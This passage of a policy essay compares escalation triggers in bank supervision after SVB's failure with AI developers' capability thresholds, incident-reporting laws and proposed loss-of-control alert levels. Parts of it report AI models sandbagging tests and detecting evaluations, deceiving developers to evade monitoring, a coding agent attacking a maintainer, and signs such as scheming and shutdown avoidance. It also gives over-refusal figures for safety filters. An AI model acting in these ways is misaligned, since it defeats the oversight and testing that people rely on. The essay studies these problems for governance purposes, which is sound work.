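
The 2023 review attributed the delay partly to politics. KQED summarised its two reasons as 2019 rule changes that spared all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a shift towards less assertive supervision. The review acknowledged that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The claim about supervisory culture is harder to check. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called the review's conclusions about culture its most interesting and "most nebulous".

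Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a second review from the consulting firm Starling and announced its first findings in September 2026. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report by then, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. Some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain they were right, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Starling said that the supervisors' delay was not caused by the looser regulation that Randal Quarles had overseen as vice chair, or by any directive from him.

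Both reviews came from people with a stake in the findings. Barr had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, so he was judging his own staff as well as his predecessor's policy. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), members of Congress objected that Starling appeared to have close connections to Quarles, and that Bowman had voted for Quarles's changes. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the new review appeared to "rewrite history". *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary report as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so the new review adds less evidence than its date suggests.

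The reviews agree that supervisors had enough information to act but waited. GAO's explanation, which is less tied to either side, is that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a finding to an enforcement action were often unclear. An examiner who fears being wrong and has no rule for when to escalate will tend to ask for more evidence.

### The last two days

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. The run lasted two days, which was too short for a 90-day limit to help.

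SVB might have survived longer if it had been ready to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends cash to banks against assets such as bonds. Starling listed this lack of preparation as one cause of the failure. It found no evidence that social media sped up the run, and 96% of the online discussion came after the failure had become inevitable.

Signature Bank in New York failed two days after SVB. The FDIC had taken several actions over the bank's cash and management but did not substantially lower its rating until the day before it failed. In March 2023, the agency estimated that the two failures would cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion.

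### Compulsory triggers or judgement

The case for compulsory triggers rests on the long delays before 1991, 2008 and 2023, when many supervisors saw trouble but did not use their powers. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider triggers tied to unsafe practices before those practices reduce capital, and asked the Federal Reserve for measurable criteria for escalation. According to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024), FDIC officials planned to change their procedures to require examiners to escalate in certain cases rather than just consider it.

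The trigger is hard to choose. Deducting unrecorded losses on bonds from capital would have shown that SVB was close to insolvent by the autumn of 2022. But American banks together had more than $600 billion of such losses at the end of that year, and nearly all of them survived because their depositors stayed. Adding a test for the share of deposits above the insurance limit would have removed many of these false alarms. Starling's finding that several weaknesses combined to bring SVB down supports using both tests. However, the pair is easy to choose with hindsight, and it would have missed most of the banks that failed in 2008 because of bad property loans.

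A public trigger can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If depositors learn that a regulator has been forced to act against their bank, those who are uninsured may withdraw their deposits at once, much as traders may sell before a trading halt. Supervisors who use judgement can work with the bank privately while it raises money.

These objections apply mainly to triggers based on a bank's accounts. At SVB, examiners used their judgement to identify the problems, and the delay came afterwards. Regulators could still let examiners use their judgement to identify problems, but set a deadline for the bank to fix each one. If the bank missed it, the case would go to enforcement unless a named official recorded a reason to wait. Regulators would not have to guess which risk will bring down the next bank, and the first step of enforcement could stay confidential.

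### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have instead given examiners more room for judgement, while asking them to concentrate on the largest risks. The Federal Reserve (2025) told staff in October 2025 to focus on "material financial risks" and to take timely, proportionate action. *Federal Reserve Board Releases Memo Regarding Approach To Bank Supervision* (Meade, 2025) reports that the memo warned them against giving too much attention to paperwork and procedures. For lesser problems, examiners can now make observations that a bank is free to ignore.

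In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also changed its rating system for large banks. A bank with a single "deficient-1" rating, the milder of two failing grades, can now count as well managed. SVB's parent company had one such rating in 2022, for governance and controls, so it would have counted as well managed under the new rule.

On 27 August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finalised a joint rule on when examiners can act. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* describes two tests. The agencies can take enforcement action over an unsafe practice only if it has caused material harm or is likely to. To make a formal finding, examiners need only reasonably expect harm. The agencies declined to put numbers on "likely" or "material".

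SVB's bonds and deposits were clearly material financial risks, so this focus might have helped there. But if staff hesitated because they feared being wrong, demanding stronger evidence could make them wait longer. Some banks will also be examined less often. Since September 2026, healthy banks with up to $6 billion in assets have been able to qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). The previous limit was $3 billion.

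Other changes address the delay directly. The Federal Reserve now requires monthly reports that let examiners take unresolved concerns straight to senior officials. On 6 October 2026 Bowman announced that the Fed would reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader, because committees had delayed action and obscured who was responsible. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) adds that she wants to update fixed-dollar size limits every five years, which would avoid the drift that made the 1988 stock market triggers too sensitive. The reports and the new structure should make it clearer who is waiting and why, but they set no point at which that person must act.

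## AI developers' capability thresholds, 2023 to mid-2026

Some AI developers try to act earlier than bank supervisors, who usually learn of a danger from existing losses or bad management. These developers try to act on evidence that a new model could help someone cause great harm, even if nobody has yet used it that way. Twelve companies had published rules for doing this by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The first three to publish were Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

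### Why test for ability

The harms these companies plan for are very large and mostly have no precedent. In the first of the policies, Anthropic (2023) was concerned with events that kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ladder triggered only by such an event would come too late to prevent the first one.

The risk of theft is another reason to act early. A model's abilities depend on a large file of numbers called its weights. A thief who copies the file can cheaply train away the safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Strong security therefore has to be in place before the model becomes dangerous.

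A test of a model's ability measures only part of the risk. To carry out a biological attack, someone must also want to kill people, get hold of materials and avoid being caught. A high score is still a reason to add protection, much as overheating fuel is a reason to evacuate people near a reactor even while the containment building is intact.

### Anthropic's policy of 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what people can find elsewhere. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying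 itself and surviving without human help.

Anthropic promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, its security would be good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the weights and even a government would find stealing them expensive. It would release the model only if leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from it and failed.

Anthropic planned to test each model every time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to be triggered at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering one test would therefore reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next. The policy also specified what would happen after a test was triggered.

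| Situation | What Anthropic promised to do |
|---|---|
| Security for the next level is ready | Activate it before training continues |
| Security is not ready | Pause training and study the risk |
| The study shows that the test was too cautious | Write new tests and update the policy before resuming |
| The study shows that the model is close to the next level | Keep training paused until the security is in place |
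| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the weights and bring in the chief executive and head of security to consider deleting them |
| A model already on sale proves more capable than earlier tests showed | Take no new customers and check existing uses for an emergency |

If security wasn't ready, the developer would pause before doing the analysis, so nobody first had to persuade others that a pause was needed. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

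A stand-down rule also allowed a model to move to a lower level if defences improved or the dangerous information became widely available. Anthropic did not count availability through other companies' models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that was still rated high after safeguards, and would stop developing one that was still rated critical.

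The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two rungs, High and Critical. They apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer to persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind still has an exploratory threshold for manipulation.

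A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. At that point OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. A critique of the trial version, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had argued that the Critical thresholds seemed too high when a mistake could be fatal. OpenAI first used the Critical rating in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, after saying that it would rewrite the framework.

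The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. If a model reached a warning threshold before the protections were ready, Google said it would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions such as more precise tests. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still has alert thresholds, set slightly below the actual capability thresholds, but reaching one now leads to a "response plan" with no explicit pause.

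The table compares the three companies' rules on biological and chemical weapons. The Anthropic column follows version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Google's threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could be catastrophic | High: the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
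| Test | No fixed test; staff weigh all the evidence in regular risk reports | Ability tests during development and before release | "Early warning" tests before a new model's first release |
| Safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, vetted access, security against theft | Protection against misuse before release; security during development | Protection against misuse and a written safety case before release; security against insiders and well-resourced criminals |
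| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Is a stop promised? | Not at this threshold | Release waits for safeguards; development halts only at Critical | Release waits until Google judges the risk acceptable; development needs adequate security |

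None of these triggers is a number that an outsider could check, unlike a bank's capital ratio or a fall in a share index. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave the decision to judgement, so the result depends heavily on who judges and what they do when unsure.

### Two precautionary decisions

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model needed them but, unlike with its earlier models, could not rule this out. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

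OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it High as a precaution. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google's alert threshold for weapons of this kind.

Better tests would not have settled the question quickly. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests. The models' scores were too high to show that the risk was low, but answering questions well does not prove that a model can help someone make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

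Acting while in doubt was reasonable under the cost-loss rule, because the protections were a small burden compared with the harm of a biological attack, and the companies could remove them later. In effect, the companies applied the protections when they could not prove that the model was safe. Anthropic had prepared for this in October 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to show that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

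### What the precautions cost

The main new protection for Claude was a set of AI models that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's researchers reported in a paper that an early version raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by about 24%.

If one request in a million came from someone planning an attack, filters with a refusal rate of about 0.38% would turn away roughly 3,800 harmless requests for each dangerous one, even if they caught every attacker. That is still worthwhile if a refusal wastes only a minute or two. Biologists and doctors bear more of the burden because they ask the questions most likely to set off the filters, so Anthropic exempts some trusted users.

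To reduce the cost of monitoring ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a fast filter to check whether a conversation concerned biology and a slower model to examine those that did. Users gave up some privacy because staff could review flagged conversations, and OpenAI could suspend accounts.

Anthropic's security measures affected its own employees more than its customers. They included limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a large file of model weights unnoticed. Anthropic said it had been able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at "reasonable costs" to the company, but doubted it could do the same at higher levels.

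### The end of the promise to pause

In the executive summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the original commitment was to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that general promise on 24 February 2026.

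Anthropic gave several reasons. The tests were ambiguous, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The US government had moved towards promoting AI competitiveness, and Anthropic saw little progress on federal safety rules. A single company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

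Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good protections and its own are worse. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases, and in the July text it says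 that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which does not require it to pause.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time magazine that the change was evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm. Another objection comes from a footnote in Anthropic's own 2023 policy, which said that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The policy allowed an exception for a reckless rival only in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

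Uncertain test results are a weak reason for dropping the pause. In May 2025 Anthropic dealt with the same uncertainty by assuming its model might be dangerous. The argument about rivals is stronger, but it depends on the kind of harm. If another company already sells a model that will help anyone make a weapon, withholding Claude protects few people. But a model that might escape human control adds a new danger, however many others exist. Google DeepMind partly recognises this difference. Its staff can consider rivals' models when they assess safeguards against misuse, but its list of factors for models that could automate AI research or undermine human control does not mention rivals.

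The remaining conditions for a delay will also be hard to meet. Several companies release powerful models within months of one another, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is in doubt about competitors, whereas doubt about a model led to a pause under the 2023 policy.

### Developers as their own examiners

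A High rating can delay a product, and the people who assign it work for the company that wants to sell the product. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety group's advice. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework an improvement overall but says its governance section is thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

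The decisions of 2025 show that companies will sometimes restrict themselves without proof of danger. But these steps were easy to take and still let the companies release their models, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a long and expensive delay. An honest developer can also misjudge its own product, as Boeing did with the MD-11's bearing.

Outside testing helps. Before ChatGPT agent launched, Britain's AI Security Institute found ways around the product's biological safeguards. Anthropic now requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and the public version leaves out important parts. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request a review and approve the choice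 of reviewers.

### Models that recognise a test

Capability tests can also underestimate a model. A model with ordinary safety training may refuse to answer a question about weapons even though it could answer, so Anthropic warned in 2023 that testers must get past such refusals. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to detect.

In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with a document saying that a score above 50% would lead to training that removed its arithmetic skill. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. This shows that a model can keep its score below a threshold it knows about, but not that models underperform in ordinary tests, because Apollo had given this one a reason to fail.

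Models increasingly recognise tests without such a hint. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Those tests measured behaviour, which a model can easily change when it thinks someone is watching. Suspicion alone should affect a test of biology knowledge less, unless the model also has a reason to hide what it knows.

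If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI plans to find a test method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Sandbagging could distort further tests of the same kind in the same way, so independent evidence is more useful. Google DeepMind can judge whether models are speeding up AI research by looking at the pace of its own research as well as test scores.

### Thresholds that move

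The policies have changed often, sometimes shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activation, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that a few employees stealing a model would add little to it. That may be right, but the timing made it look as though the company had lowered the standard to meet it.

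Some changes are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered models that significantly helped expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. In May, Anthropic raised the ability required, so that a model must replace expertise that only a few hundred specialists have, but it also extended the threshold to less severe weapons, those capable of harm comparable to Covid-19.

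Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research has changed twice since February. At first, a model met it if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under the July version, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so twice the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year.

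Anthropic compares the pace of research with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI. If automation doubled the speed of research but other causes halved it, the overall pace would stay the same and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has "proven difficult to operationalize", but a model could be doing a large share of the research before the threshold was crossed.

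Google tightened its rules in one respect in April 2026, when it added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind (2025) had "sharpened" its definitions of the main thresholds in September 2025. But Google's staff can move an alert if a model sets it off and they decide the model is still far from the real threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed for the possibility that its tests were overcautious, but it required training to stop until the company had written new ones.

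Revising a trigger can be sensible, as the history of collision warnings and stock market halts shows. American nuclear plants and stock exchanges need a regulator's approval to change theirs. But Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody outside the company's governance has to agree.

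## AI incident-reporting laws and proposed alert levels, 2024 to 2026

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The laws specify what developers must report, to whom and by when, but they seldom require anyone to stop or restrict the AI system. Researchers have proposed alert levels and emergency plans to fill that gap, but no proposal yet has all the parts of an escalation ladder.

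### What developers have to report

The three American laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law, SB 53, came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. It applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

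- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

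A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a broader category of "serious incident", which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to report these incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for the most powerful general-purpose models.

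The New York deadlines in the table come from the Assembly's version of the final amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

| Rule | Who gets the report | Deadline | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
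| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Rules for high-risk systems postponed |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies to developers that signed it |
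| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 if the risk is imminent | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 if the risk is imminent | Takes effect in January 2027 |

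In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 depends on those rules, so it should have little practical effect before then. A separate duty to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. In Illinois, many of the main duties do not begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

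The laws also differ in when the time limit starts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by continuing to investigate. American reactor operators have a similar rule, but with 15 minutes to notify the authorities.

The 24-hour reporting limit in California's SB 53 applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, and a theft of model weights does not count until somebody is hurt. If a developer learns that thieves have a dangerous model and are about to use it, the law sets no deadline for telling anyone.

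### Notice without a prescribed response

California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report and may send reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised summary every year. SB 53 does not require the office to intervene after an incident or the developer to switch anything off.

A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then convened the working group whose advice shaped SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

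SB 53 attaches actions to levels indirectly. A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it responds to critical incidents. The state therefore enforces the steps the company chose. If a company promises to pause, breaking the promise is a violation, but if it says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing, as Anthropic now does in some cases, there is very little to enforce. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

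The fine for breaking the framework or failing to report an incident is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fine does not apply to them. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

The EU comes closer to requiring a response. Under Article 73, a company that reports a serious incident must investigate it and take corrective action. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the product from the market. The EU has delayed the date these duties take effect.

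There is a reasonable case for starting with notice requirements, because nobody knows how often critical incidents happen, and a government that hasn't collected any reports has little basis for setting triggers. California and New York also exempt the reports from public records laws, which should make companies more candid. But a ladder that ends with a notification depends on the recipient knowing what to do next, and neither state's law includes a plan for the office that receives the reports.

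### Eight criteria and ten incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies its own procedure to ten incidents to find out whether rules like these would catch the right events. The procedure has three outcomes: "escalate" means governments need to coordinate internationally, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

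The table applies the eight criteria to one incident. Thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of other people, including children, without their consent. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour.

| Criterion | Question | The Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes overall, though nobody can show that a particular image would not exist without Grok |
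| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as a military matter? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a mass-casualty weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? | No |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Yes, so assess the images together |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at least level 4 out of 5? | Each image might score 2 or 3; together, the researchers judged, they pass |
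| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes: escalate |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Not needed for the outcome |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided harm reveal a weakness elsewhere? | Not needed for the outcome |

Without the fourth criterion, assessors would have judged each image separately, and none would have been severe enough. It is less clear that the images met the fifth criterion. Gomez and colleagues report that the images scored 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach level 4 in any, and the procedure has no rule for combining categories. On a strict reading, the outcome should have been an alert.

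| Incident | Outcome | Main reason or circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate | Met an immediate trigger |
| Grok images | Escalate | Severe as a pattern |
| Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe as a pattern |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unidentified |
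| Alleged plot to use ricin in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible damage |
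| Pro-Russian websites planted disinformation for chatbots to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible damage |

The psychological harm incident has the same scoring problem as the Grok images. If both became alerts, the procedure would have escalated three incidents instead of five. The procedure also discards the school shooting case because AI did not cause the shooting, even though OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations and the company's own escalation ladder allegedly failed.

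The test also can't show how many false alarms the procedure would produce, because the researchers chose ten notable incidents and no ordinary ones. They made the judgements themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. The test is therefore better evidence of where the rules are unclear than of how often they work.

### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues identified four features of existing rules that are likely to hide incidents. The first is a requirement for proof of harm even when the danger is obvious earlier. A developer may see that someone has copied a model's weights but not what the thief does with them. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. The researchers would treat theft of weights, help with mass-casualty weapons and loss of developer control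 the same way. They argue that early escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the damage.

The researchers slightly misread SB 53 when they write that a theft of weights counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The property wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. For the duty to report, only death or bodily injury counts. A theft that ruined a company without hurting anyone would not be reportable unless it met the much higher test for a catastrophic risk, so the gap is wider than the researchers suggest. They are right that a model's deception of its developer is the only trigger in SB 53 that needs no confirmed harm. The EU code seems less open to this criticism because it sets a five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights.

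Rules can also miss harm that builds up across many small events. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. DORA, the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, requires firms to count together computer failures that have the same root cause.

A third weakness is a threshold that nobody can apply in practice. A developer deciding whether an AI system has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" would need to know every relevant obligation and how a violation of each would show up in its data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear but very high. The researchers point out that a breach causing psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both. They don't mention that a single injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or loss of control,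 though that rule would probably not cover their example, since the harm is not bodily. DORA's thresholds, which include disruption to more than 10% of users, an outage of more than 24 hours and losses above €100,000, are lower and easier to measure.

The fourth weakness, and the hardest to fix, is that reporting laws are written for events that start and finish, but some harms continuously occur at a low level. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Classifying this as an incident would mean a permanent alert, but otherwise nobody has to report it.

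The researchers therefore propose issuing an alert when the rate changes. Suppose 0.07% of 700 million weekly users show such signs, and regulators set a tolerance of 0.08%. Crossing it would mean another 70,000 people were affected, which would be worth investigating even if nobody yet knew the cause. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way.

This would work only if developers measured the same things, and their categories currently differ. A trigger based on change also treats the starting level as normal, so it would not show whether 0.07% is already too high. A developer that sets its own baseline has a reason to set it high.

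Developers hold most of the data that could trigger an early warning, but they have the least incentive to report it. However, Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems. Gomez and colleagues also found no binding AI rule that requires anyone to report near misses, although aviation has collected such reports since the 1970s.

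### Proposed warning levels

An escalation ladder would need its highest levels for loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research institute RAND, found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers did not agree on the best warning signs, and companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. The report recommended that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory.

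In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a scale with five warning levels above a baseline of zero. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven signs to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

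| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None of the signs |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more signs in the same system, or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or AI systems actively undermining safety measures |
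| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare their scale to DEFCON and Britain's terrorism threat levels. But its levels have no required actions, decision-makers or time limits, so for now it is closer to a severity scale than an escalation ladder. The institute plans to publish practical measures later.

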